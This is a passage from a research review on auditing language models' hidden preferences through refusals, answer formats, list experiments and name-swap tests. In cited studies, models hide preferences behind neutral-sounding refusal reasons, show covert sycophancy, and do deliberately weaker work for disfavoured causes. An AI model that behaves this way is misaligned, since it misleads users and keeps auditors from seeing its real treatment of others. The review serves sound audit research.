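The researchers used a language model to sort the refusals by stated reason. The reason was neutrality in 92% of Model B's refusals. In 63% to 77% of refusals from Models C, D and E, it was that the decision was a personal one for the user. Model A's refusals most often included no reason.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also changed with preference. Every type of refusal became rarer as an entity's rating rose, but among the refusals that remained, the share citing "personal decision" grew and the share citing "neutrality" shrank. Users who asked about a poorly rated entity were therefore more likely to be told that the model had to stay neutral, even though the need for neutrality should apply to well-rated entities too. An auditor who took the stated reasons at face value would have attributed most of these refusals to general caution and missed their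 relation to preference.

### Refusal as an expression of preference

These results make it less clear that audits should treat willingness to answer as a nuisance and remove it. The model in the earlier example answers questions about Company A twice as often as questions about Company B, but equally favourably. If it refuses because of a rule about some topic connected with B, its answers may be the better guide to its preference. But if it refuses because it disfavours B, the refusals are part of how it treats B, and an auditor who discards them loses the only evidence of that preference.

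Avoidance can reflect a preference in other settings too. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that models that had to choose between tasks avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would be helpful, and called this "covert sycophancy". A test that looked only at the models' answers would have missed it.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) scored whether a system took a position separately from what the position was, and counted a reply that took no position as a refusal. In 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking for the system's view on a topic. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else, so dropping the refusals would have removed nearly every other group from the comparison. All six systems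 gave users the answer they wanted about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda attributes their restraint on politics to policy rather than inability.

Some replies open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer the question. In the study of American and North Korean mental health cases, Kashif and colleagues found this in 28 of 160 scored replies about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Most of the refusals were in the North Korean cases, so counting disclaimers as refusals would have made the gap in refusals look smaller. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend recording disclaimers as a third category, separate from refusals and answers.

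The preference a refusal indicates also depends on the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured refusals to write harmful text about demographic groups and found the highest rates for Jews and Muslims among the religious groups it tested. Such refusals may protect the people concerned, whereas refusing to recommend a charity denies it a possible donation.

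To tell whether a model disfavours a company or is avoiding the subject, an auditor can make opposite requests, for example by asking it to argue for buying from Company B and then against it. A model that refuses both requests is probably avoiding the subject. If it refuses only the request to argue for B, disfavour is more likely, although a rule against promoting that kind of company would have the same effect.

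### Whether a third cause explains both

Slama and colleagues found a correlation between preference and refusal, but preference may not cause the refusals. Controversy could also explain the correlation. A model may have learned from its training data that an entity attracts criticism, which would lower the entity's rating. It may also have learned to avoid controversial subjects, which would raise the refusal rate. The published prompts hide the type of entity, so outsiders can't easily check how controversial each entity is.

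For controversy to account for the entire correlation between low ratings and refusals, its own correlations with the two measures must multiply to the same figure. Controversy would need a correlation of about 0.91 with each measure to explain Model C's 0.83, and about 0.75 with each to explain Model A's 0.57. It could easily explain part of the relationship in every model, but it could explain all of it in Model C only if ranking the actors by controversy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by preference.

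Other experiments show that models refuse for reasons unrelated to preference. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients. GPT-5.5 refused all 50 requests to send it to the Democratic National Committee and 47 of 50 for the Trump campaign, but only 16 of 50 for the Chinese Communist Party. Caution about American campaign donations is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a preference for the Chinese Communist Party over both main American parties.

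Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated sensitivity from approval more directly. They gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place, and varied whether a request supported the government and whether it would help people organise. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China. Their refusals depended more on whether the request would help people organise than on its political direction, and they refused more even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. This pattern is consistent with avoidance of anything that could mobilise Chinese citizens, not with hostility to the government.

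The subject of race seems to have a similar effect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models adopt demographic personas and fitted a regression to their unnecessary refusals. Both Black and White personas substantially increased refusals, which is easier to explain by caution about race than by a preference for either group. The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, and the task also had a strong effect.

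Familiarity could be another common cause, if models rate little-known entities poorly and also have less to say about them. Evidence on brands suggests that familiarity alone does not determine choice. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that in 26 of 42 categories, the brand models named most often differed from the one they picked most often after making a shortlist. For example, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and most often named Chrome but picked Firefox.

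Either preference or controversy could explain the interaction in Slama and colleagues' regression. A model that refuses because it likes neither option should answer readily once one of them is acceptable, and the table shows few extra attempts for mixed pairs. But a similar result could arise if each controversial name independently cut the chance of an answer to, say, one in five. A pair with one such name would then take 5 attempts on average and a pair with two would take 25, so the second name would add far more attempts than the first. A regression of this form, fitted to such data, can also predict few attempts for mixed pairs. The raw counts for those pairs would be more informative, because independent caution about one name should still cause refusals when the other is well liked.

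The same model's refusals can change direction between tasks, which is the strongest evidence against a single fixed cause. Slama and colleagues also counted refusals on a reading test where a correct answer would supposedly win money for an entity. Model C again refused more for less-preferred entities, with a correlation of 0.69 between preference and ease of getting an answer. Model D had refused donation questions more often for less-preferred entities, but on the reading test it refused more often for preferred ones (−0.54). If either controversy or preference always increased refusals, Model D should have leaned the same way in both tasks. Model E showed no significant relationship, and Models A and B did not refuse.

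The reasons given for refusing on the reading test offer some support for the preference explanation. When Model E's refusals cited a lack of support for the entity, that entity was almost always among its least preferred. Model C's refusals also cited this reason more often for less-preferred entities. But for those entities they were also more likely to cite cheating, an objection that should have applied equally to every entity.

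An auditor could test whether controversy or fame explains unequal refusals by having people rate each actor on both, then comparing refusals for actors that have matching ratings but differ in how much the model prefers them. Without this comparison, unequal refusals are a reason to investigate a possible preference but not enough to establish one.

### Task performance

Slama and colleagues also tested whether preference affects the quality of answers that name no entity, unlike refusals and recommendations, which are decisions about what to say about one. They used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The simulated user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000, which the user would donate to a particular entity.

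Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. The differences in accuracy were tiny. Model C's ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Model D tended to be less accurate when a preferred entity would benefit (−0.24). That result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but a second set of 3,270 questions gave a similar and statistically significant result. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

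The researchers then gave the models longer tasks that involved using software tools: 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. Each model worked on behalf of its five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, attempting each task five times per entity. Preference had no significant effect on either benchmark.

Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the agentic tests could have missed small effects. Each model had 2,650 runs on GAIA and 800 on Cybench, split equally between preferred and non-preferred entities. If half the runs succeeded and all were independent, a difference in success rate would need to be about 4 percentage points on GAIA or 7 on Cybench to reach significance. The tests would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

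*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* followed up with tasks that leave more room for effort, including essays and grant abstracts. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try harder raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

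When winning would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research, judges preferred the model's work to work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had already removed the refusals, so some models that agreed to do the task apparently did it less well. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same experiments, adds that the only clear advantage for preferred outcomes came from worse work for strongly disfavoured policies. Strong aversions may therefore show up more readily in refusals and poor work than preferences do in extra effort.

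The test of persistence gave a more positive result. In the bitcoin experiment, the payment tool always returned an error, and Betley and colleagues counted how many times each model tried again. With refusals excluded, the number of attempts correlated with the model's stated liking for the recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that whether preference affects effort depends on how researchers measure effort, since a model can give up sooner on a task without becoming any worse at answering questions.

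*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' reported motivation for a task correlated strongly with both their effort and their performance. However, that study compared different tasks, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that a model may report more motivation for a task because it expects to do well at it. Slama and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only who benefits.

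Slama and colleagues suggest that the effects may be weak because training models to be helpful gives them a strong tendency to perform well whoever benefits. Another explanation they offer is that the preferences are associations learned from text, which influence a choice between names but little else. The difference matters for safety because, if the first explanation is right, helpfulness training might only be suppressing preferences that could reappear in other circumstances.

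### Limits of the preference measure

In an early version of the study, the models refused so often that the researchers could not interpret the accuracy results. They therefore changed the prompts to encourage answers and repeated questions that still got none. This produced valid answers in more than 98% of cases for nearly every model and task, but it also meant that the study measured preferences under some pressure to answer.

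Repeating a question until the model answers produces an answer for almost every pair, but for any one pair the shares are the same as if the refusals had been discarded. Repetition therefore does not correct for refusals that depend on the choice. If a model leans towards A and B equally often but refuses four out of five times when it leans towards B, repetition will make an even split look like an 83% preference for A.

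The study tested only donation recipients and deliberately limited the models' reasoning before they answered. The results might differ for companies or politicians, or if the models reasoned at length. The format also matters, since *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in one-off decisions than in strategic games.

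Slama and colleagues suggest testing whether preference causes refusals by changing the context or altering a model's internal activity. If an intervention raised an entity's rating without changing anything else, and refusals about it then fell, preference would explain the refusals much better than controversy would.

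## Experiments that changed the answer options or the setting

Slama and colleagues measured preferences under some pressure to answer, and every forced-choice question applies such pressure. That pressure may bring out a preference the model would not have volunteered, or produce a choice where the model has no preference. Researchers have tested this by adding neutral answers to forced-choice questions and by putting the same choice in a different setting.

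### From political questionnaires to utilities

Many early studies of language models' opinions used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with four levels of agreement for each political statement and no neutral answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most of these studies forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to pick. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it phrased the statement, and changed again when the models could reply at length.

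Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choice between pairs of outcomes instead. They drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and told 23 models to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices to estimate each outcome's average utility and how much that utility fluctuated.

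The choices fitted this model better as language models grew larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems. They also reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

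Coherent choices do not by themselves show that the model had these values before the question forced it to choose. A model can also rank options consistently by following an arbitrary rule, for example when it breaks ties, as the alphabetical sorting in Slama and colleagues' study illustrates.

### Adding a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives by asking GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another. They asked about every pair of 11 countries, in both directions, using both a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and the same scale without the midpoint.

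On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored the same. Khan and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy came largely from the format.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o's preferences between countries were not strong enough for it to express them when it could choose the midpoint. It may still have had such preferences, because a model trained to express equal concern for everyone would choose the midpoint even if it favoured some nationalities when forced to decide. Those preferences could matter in an application that requires the model to rank people.

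A neutral answer is also ambiguous. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human surveys in which some people chose the middle category because they held a moderate view, and others because they were undecided or did not want to disclose their view. An auditor can partly separate these meanings by offering "equal", "it depends" and "prefer not to answer" as separate options.

### Stated values and decisions in context

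*Mind the Gap* tested whether allowing neutral answers makes a model's stated preferences better predictors of its decisions. The study compared 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity, in 24 models. To measure stated preferences, it asked which of two values should take priority, using five phrasings and both orders. To measure decisions, it used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system had to choose between two actions, each supported by different values. For example, reporting a lie might support truthfulness, while letting the lie stand in order to save a life might support protection.

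The researchers ranked the values once from the statements and once from the decisions, leaving out neutral answers, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. The result depended heavily on where they allowed neutral answers:

| Stated preferences | Decisions in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
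| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 occurs because neutral answers let a model avoid most arbitrary choices. The 16 values form 120 pairs, and a model might have a firm priority in 40 of them and none in the other 80. In a forced-choice format, its answers to those 80 are more or less arbitrary and obscure its priorities in the 40.

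The same result is also evidence in favour of forced choice. The dilemmas in the second row still forced a decision, and arbitrary decisions would not have matched the priorities the models volunteered. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the match was closer in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58). There was no such relationship in the other two rows.

The collapse in the third row is harder to interpret, because some models chose neutral answers so often that they left few decisions from which to rank their values. Versions of Mistral 3 8B chose neutral answers in nearly every dilemma. If a model did so in 95% of dilemmas, 150 decisions would remain for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero could then mean that the model has no stable priorities, or only that 150 unusual cases are too few to show them.

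These figures may not carry over from values to actors. "It depends" is often the best answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, but a user who must buy from one of two companies needs the model to pick one. In Slama and colleagues' study, forced judgements about entities also predicted forced donation advice almost perfectly, so allowing neutral answers may remove less noise. Auditors can conclude from *Mind the Gap* that a volunteered preference is stronger evidence than a forced one, and that a ranking based on only a few non-neutral answers is unreliable.

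### Preferences that remain when models can decline

If forcing a choice only created preferences, we might expect an even split among the few choices that models still made when a neutral answer was available. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) checked this for social groups in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. They converted five bias benchmarks into two formats. In the isolated format, a model might read that a school is hiring a maths teacher and answer whether it should hire Mary. In the comparative format, it had to choose between Mary and James. The prompts never contained enough information to determine the answer.

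Differences were usually much larger when a model had to choose between two people than when it was asked about each one separately. In one benchmark about giving people an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose women over men about 89% of the time but showed almost no difference between them when asked separately. A model that answers "yes" about both Mary and James treats them equally, so a slight preference can appear only when it must choose one of them for a job. When the researchers added enough information to determine the answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

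Marcuzzi and colleagues then added "Prefer not to answer" to the comparative questions and measured the balance of the remaining answers. Their results for gender are more mixed than the marginal effect they describe. In three of the benchmarks, models mostly kept answering, and the imbalance changed by at least five percentage points in only 8 of 30 cases, growing in all 8. In the other two benchmarks, models usually declined to answer, and the imbalance changed by that much in 15 of 20 cases, shrinking in 13.

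Most models attributed toxic statements almost exclusively to men, whether or not they could decline. But in the benchmark about advantages, Llama 3.1 70B declined 92% of the time when it could, and the share of its remaining choices that favored women fell from about 89% to 66%. Forcing a choice had exaggerated the model's preference for women, though some of that preference remained when it could decline.

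A model's stated indifference is also unreliable. Some models described their choices as random but often picked the same group after the researchers swapped the groups' order. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attributed toxic statements to men about 98% of the time even when instructed to answer randomly, though other models came much closer to an even split.

Asking models to reason step by step changed the results too, generally increasing the imbalance in comparative questions but having little effect in isolated ones. Reasoning can also change how often a model takes a side. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) found that GPT models refused controversial questions most often when answering directly, and much less often when the prompt asked for reasoning. An auditor comparing two formats therefore has to keep the amount of reasoning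 the same.

Changing the format can reverse a comparison between models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the models when it chose from listed answers and the lowest when it replied freely, mainly because it declined to take a side more often. Forced formats also don't skew results in a consistent direction. In earlier work reviewed in *GYROval* (2026), some researchers found that these formats weakened models' apparent values, and others found that the formats strengthened them.

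### Judging national viewpoints

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, offered models more than two answer options in questions about countries. They wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two conflicting national viewpoints from among the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. Four models had to choose the correct viewpoint or answer that both were incorrect or both equally correct. At first, the models were not told which country held each viewpoint.

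On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. It could have chosen either of two neutral answers but never did, so being forced to pick a side cannot explain the result. Llama 4 Maverick answered "both equally correct" 43% of the time and divided most of its other answers fairly evenly. A question without neutral answers would have hidden this difference in the two models' willingness to take sides.

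The viewpoints differed in content, so GPT-4o mini may have chosen the American accounts because they seemed more accurate or better written. To test whether the countries' names mattered, Salnikov and colleagues labelled each viewpoint with its country's name. On events involving the United Kingdom and the United States, the labels raised GPT-4o mini's choice of the American viewpoint from 76% to 91%. They instead moved Qwen2.5 72B towards neutrality, raising its "equally correct" answers from 9% to 73%.

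The researchers also swapped the labels, so that the American viewpoint appeared under China's name and vice versa. On those events, "both incorrect" answers rose from 26% with the correct labels to 76% in Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0% to 67% in Qwen. Some models may have noticed that the labels were wrong, so swapping names on well-known events can test whether a model recognises the error instead of whether it favours a country. An audit comparing two companies avoids this problem if its product descriptions could plausibly belong to either.

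### Changing the deployment context

A model's preference can change with the task even when the answer options stay the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, four of them subjective, such as having "better vibes" or "cooler people". Each choice appeared in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The models reasoned within the context before choosing. This experiment and a second one on utilities produced more than 1.2 million decisions in total.

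Changing the context mattered far more than rewording the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Changing the temperature produced significant differences in 5% of comparisons, which chance could explain at the study's 5% significance threshold.

Some of the changes went in the same direction for all five models. Compared with its own average, each model ranked countries in the Global North higher when asked the bare question and countries in the Global South higher when writing a vlog script. On subjective traits, the gap between the two groups changed by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15. An audit that used only the bare question would have overstated how much these models favoured the North in other tasks.

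The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work with 50 outcomes. The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, because large differences, such as the one between nuclear war and gaining money, appeared in every context. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and these changes were concentrated in subjects such as human life and animal welfare.

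Exchange rates, which express how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, were less stable. The study calculated them as ratios of utilities after setting the utility of "no change" to zero. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For pairs of a human life and a sum of money, the median was 1.89 times. When the second utility in a ratio is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, if the first utility is 2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 20 to 10. This may partly explain the much larger shifts that the study found for some pairs.

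These results do not show whether the context changes what a model prefers or what it expects the user to want. A model may choose Brazil over Switzerland in a vlog script because it is imitating vloggers. Either way, a test of bare questions could miss a loyalty that appears only in news articles.

### Refusals that depend on the setting

A model told to choose may still not answer, and the setting can determine whether it does. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. They had to reply with only "yes" or "no" in one of Switzerland's four national languages. The prompt contained either a brief summary of the proposal, a longer description, or the full official booklet with arguments from both sides.

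Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions when it received the brief summary in German, but only 13% with the full text. In Romansh, it refused 54%. Grok 4.20 showed the opposite pattern in French, refusing 50% to 73% of the questions with the two longer texts and fewer than 9% with the brief summary. Barmettler counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so some of these models may have tried to answer in the wrong format.

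Refusals also made some votes hard to interpret. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the German questions and 82% of the Romansh ones it answered, but it answered only about 28 of the 48 Romansh questions. Its share of yes votes in Romansh would be 48% if all the missing votes were no, and 90% if all were yes. Even 48% is well above the German figure, so the language did change the votes, but the size of the change is uncertain.

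In the referendums, models voted on proposals and did not have to choose between actors. Grok voted no on 94% of the German questions, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A choice between two names would remove the effect of this tendency to vote no, much as a two-interval hearing test removes the effect of a listener's tendency to answer yes or no.

The models' political alignment also differed between a general questionnaire and concrete decisions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. In the referendums, most of them agreed more with centrist parties. A model's general opinion of an actor may therefore not predict its decisions about specific cases.

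Refusal rates on political subjects can be very low when the task is less direct. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked models to write about political issues relevant to Sweden's 2026 election, and they refused in 0.9% of 146,350 outputs. The highest rate for any developer's models was 2.9%. An auditor who gets many refusals can put the comparison in a writing task, but then has to judge which actor the text favours.

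### List experiments

Social scientists have another way to ask people about views they may be reluctant to express. In a list experiment, a respondent reads several statements and reports only how many of them they agree with. One randomly chosen group gets a list of ordinary statements, and another gets the same list with a sensitive one added. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement:

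share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list contained two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The longer list added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each list 100 times. As a check, Chupilkin also added the false statement "The Sun rises in the West", which did not change the counts.

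All three models gave higher counts when the list included mass surveillance. Sonnet and Gemini also gave higher counts for the other three topics. When asked directly, however, Sonnet had answered "no" to all four topics, and Gemini had approved only of surveillance. GPT-5's answers were much the same under both methods. Chupilkin interprets the differences in Sonnet's and Gemini's answers as approval that direct questions suppress.

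The method works only if the added statement does not change the answers to the other statements and the respondent counts honestly. The check with a false statement suggests that a longer list probably does not raise the count by itself, but a disturbing statement might still affect the count in ways that a harmless one does not.

The choice of basic statements also weakens the privacy that a count provides by hiding which statements a person agreed with. Here, anyone who knows the facts will agree with exactly two of the basic statements, so an answer of three reveals agreement with the sensitive one. A model that can notice this has as much reason to hide its view as it would if asked directly. Basic statements on which answers vary would hide that view better, but they would also add random variation to the counts.

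An auditor could adapt the method to actors by adding "Company A is a trustworthy supplier" to one copy of the basic list and the same statement about Company B to another. If the average count is 2.0 for the basic list, 2.7 with A and 2.4 with B, the implied agreement rates are 70% for the statement about A and 40% for the one about B. With 100 answers for each list and no variation in the basic count, the 95% confidence interval for this 30-point difference is about 17 to 43 points.

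Unlike forced choice, the list method gives an estimate for each company as well as the difference between them, and it doesn't require the model to answer with either name. But forced choice puts both companies in one prompt, so caution about the whole question affects them equally, whereas the model may refuse a list that mentions B more often than one that mentions A. If the two methods agree, reluctance to name one company becomes a less likely explanation for the result.

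### Benchmarks that reward refusal

Some safety benchmarks also ask forced-choice questions but treat refusal as the correct response. TrustLLM, a collection of tests for language models, includes 120 questions that each offer two opposing answers; 80 are about ideology and 40 are about culture and lifestyle. *MultiTrust* (2024) uses these questions and lists "rejection" as the expected behaviour. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also includes models' refusal rates on preference questions in its analysis of fairness.

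*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) also counts refusal as less biased, even when the prompt explicitly tells the model to pick an option. One question is whether the model supports intervention to address wealth disparities or prefers to let the free market decide. Another is whether it prefers music from its own cultural background or an eclectic mix. The score is the percentage of questions that the model refuses.

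This scoring makes sense if the aim is to stop a model from promoting its own political opinions, but it does not measure whether the model favours one side. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 questions about two parties and chooses Party A in the other ten, while a second model answers all 100 and chooses each party 50 times. The first would score 90% for neutrality and the second 0%, though only the first shows any sign of favouring a party.

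If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward neutral answers, the models will refuse more forced-choice questions and give auditors less evidence about preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues found little correlation between how often models chose a neutral answer and how evenly they otherwise treated the groups, so auditors should not treat frequent neutral answers as evidence of even treatment.

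### Running forced and expanded questions together

An auditor can learn more by asking every question in both forced-choice and expanded formats than by using only one. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of how models simulate users, has a design that auditors could adapt. It gives a model the same background and alternatives in several tasks and changes only the final instruction and the list of answers. In an audit of actors, the forced version would end with two names, and the expanded version would add "equal", "it depends" and "prefer not to answer". The model should receive each version in a separate conversation so that one answer does not influence the other.

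Both versions need to list the names in both orders and vary the position of the neutral answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions with three answers, one of which was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. Although these rates are close, the model switched between "unknown" and another answer on 7.8% of the questions purely because of position.

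The auditor should also include some pairs in which one option is plainly better. A model that answers "it depends" to these pairs is avoiding the format, so its neutral answers elsewhere are weak evidence that it has no preference. Repeating the questions in several deployment contexts, with the same amount of reasoning in each, shows how widely a result applies. The auditor should count refusals separately in both versions.

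The possible results have different readings:

| Forced version | Expanded version | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | Mostly A | The model prefers A strongly enough to volunteer it. This is the best evidence of a relative preference, though it may rest on merit. |
| Mostly A | Mostly neutral | The model has a weak preference, a habit of breaking ties in A's favour or a preference that it avoids expressing. |
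| About even | Mostly neutral | There is no sign of a preference between A and B in this context. |
| About even | Mostly A | The added answers may have drawn away choices of B or changed how the model read the question. The auditor should look at individual replies. |
| Mostly A | Mostly B | The answer options are affecting the choice itself, so neither version establishes a preference. |
| Mostly refusals | Mostly neutral | The model will respond if it does not have to take a side. The forced version provides little evidence about preference. |
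| Mostly refusals | Mostly refusals | The auditor has learned about willingness to answer but not about preference, and should try another task or context. |

When the forced version favours A and the expanded one is often neutral, simple arithmetic can show where the forced preference comes from. The following derivation is not a published method. Let f be the share choosing A in the forced version, n the share of neutral answers in the expanded version, and e the share choosing A among the answers that are not neutral. If t is the share that would go to A when a model that would have answered neutrally has to choose, then:

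f = (1 − n) × e + n × t

t = (f − (1 − n) × e) ÷ n

Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when forced to choose. In the expanded version, it picks A 38% of the time, B 2%, and a neutral answer 60%. Then e is 0.95 and t is (0.80 − 0.38) ÷ 0.60, or 0.70. The model clearly favours A in some cases even when it can answer neutrally, and leans towards A in the rest when forced. If it had answered neutrally 98% of the time and split the other 2% evenly, t would be 0.81, and almost all of the forced preference would come from cases in which the model answers neutrally when it can.

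The calculation assumes that neutral answers take choices away from A and B without otherwise changing them, which is not always true. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added a third option to two-way choices made by a model called Jev. An option with a different meaning changed the model's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and a paraphrase of an existing option did so in 15%. When the original choice was close, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. An impossible value of t is a sign that the assumption has failed. For example, if a model picks A 60% of the time when forced, but 72% of the time with 20% neutral answers, t is −0.6.

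A high value of t can reflect either a habit of breaking ties or a preference that the model avoids expressing. To separate them, the auditor can repeat the forced question with a small advantage for B, such as a price 1% lower for the same product. A model that was only breaking a tie should now choose B. If it still chooses A, it is picking the worse option for the user, and the auditor can raise B's advantage step by step to find how large it must be before the model switches.

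## Audits that ask about one actor at a time

People who ask a language model about a company or a politician often ask about only one, and many auditors do the same. Some auditors invent a scenario and swap the names in it. Others ask about what the actors have actually done, and have to separate the model's treatment of an actor from the actor's record. In both cases, the findings depend partly on how the auditor handles refusals.

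### Unequal engagement and unequal analysis

*Poli-Bias* swaps the names of countries in invented accounts of war crimes and other breaches of international law. In one scenario, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the paired prompt, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian, but the date, place and numbers stay the same. The model must classify the act legally, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker, or argue the victim's case.

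Seven open-weight models each received 800 pairs of prompts, or 5,600 pairs in all. Three quarters of the pairs involved countries in active conflict or political tension, such as India and Pakistan. The rest were controls that used either real countries with no salient recent conflict, such as Sweden and Norway, or fictional ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. The models' training data contains nothing about the fictional countries, so a difference between a model's two answers about them mostly reflects ordinary inconsistency.

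Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. A refusal counted as unequal treatment only if the model refused for one country and not the other. The same rule applied to rejected premises, which are replies that dispute the scenario, for example by objecting that the events never happened or that one party is not a state. The table gives each model's average score with and without refusals and rejected premises.

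| Model | Controls | Conflict and tension pairs | Same, without refusals | Same, without rejected premises | Refused for one country only | Rejected premise for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.23 | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.45 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.90 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2.43 | 4.16 | 3.79 | 3.11 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
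| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.75 | 4.53 | 4.39 | 4.52 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.63 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 2.85 | 4.96 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 18.0% | 22.3% |

All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. For Qwen3.5 122B, most of the difference comes from whether the model engages with the scenario. Its score on the conflict and tension pairs is 2.11 points above its score on the controls, but the gap shrinks to 0.42 when responses that reject the premise are excluded. Mistral Small 3.2 almost never refuses or disputes the facts for only one country in a pair, and its gap only falls from 0.88 to 0.85.

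Qwen looks much less even-handed than Mistral on the full scores, but the order may reverse on the analysis alone. The analysis-only comparison is rough because it drops a different set of pairs for each model and the control scores still include any rejected premises.

Mistral's unequal treatment appears in the content of its answers. In one scenario, an army abducts children and forces them to fight. Mistral's legal analysis included genocide and ethnic persecution when Azerbaijan was the aggressor, but omitted both when Armenia was. Adjusting for refusals would not remove this difference, because the model answered both prompts in full.

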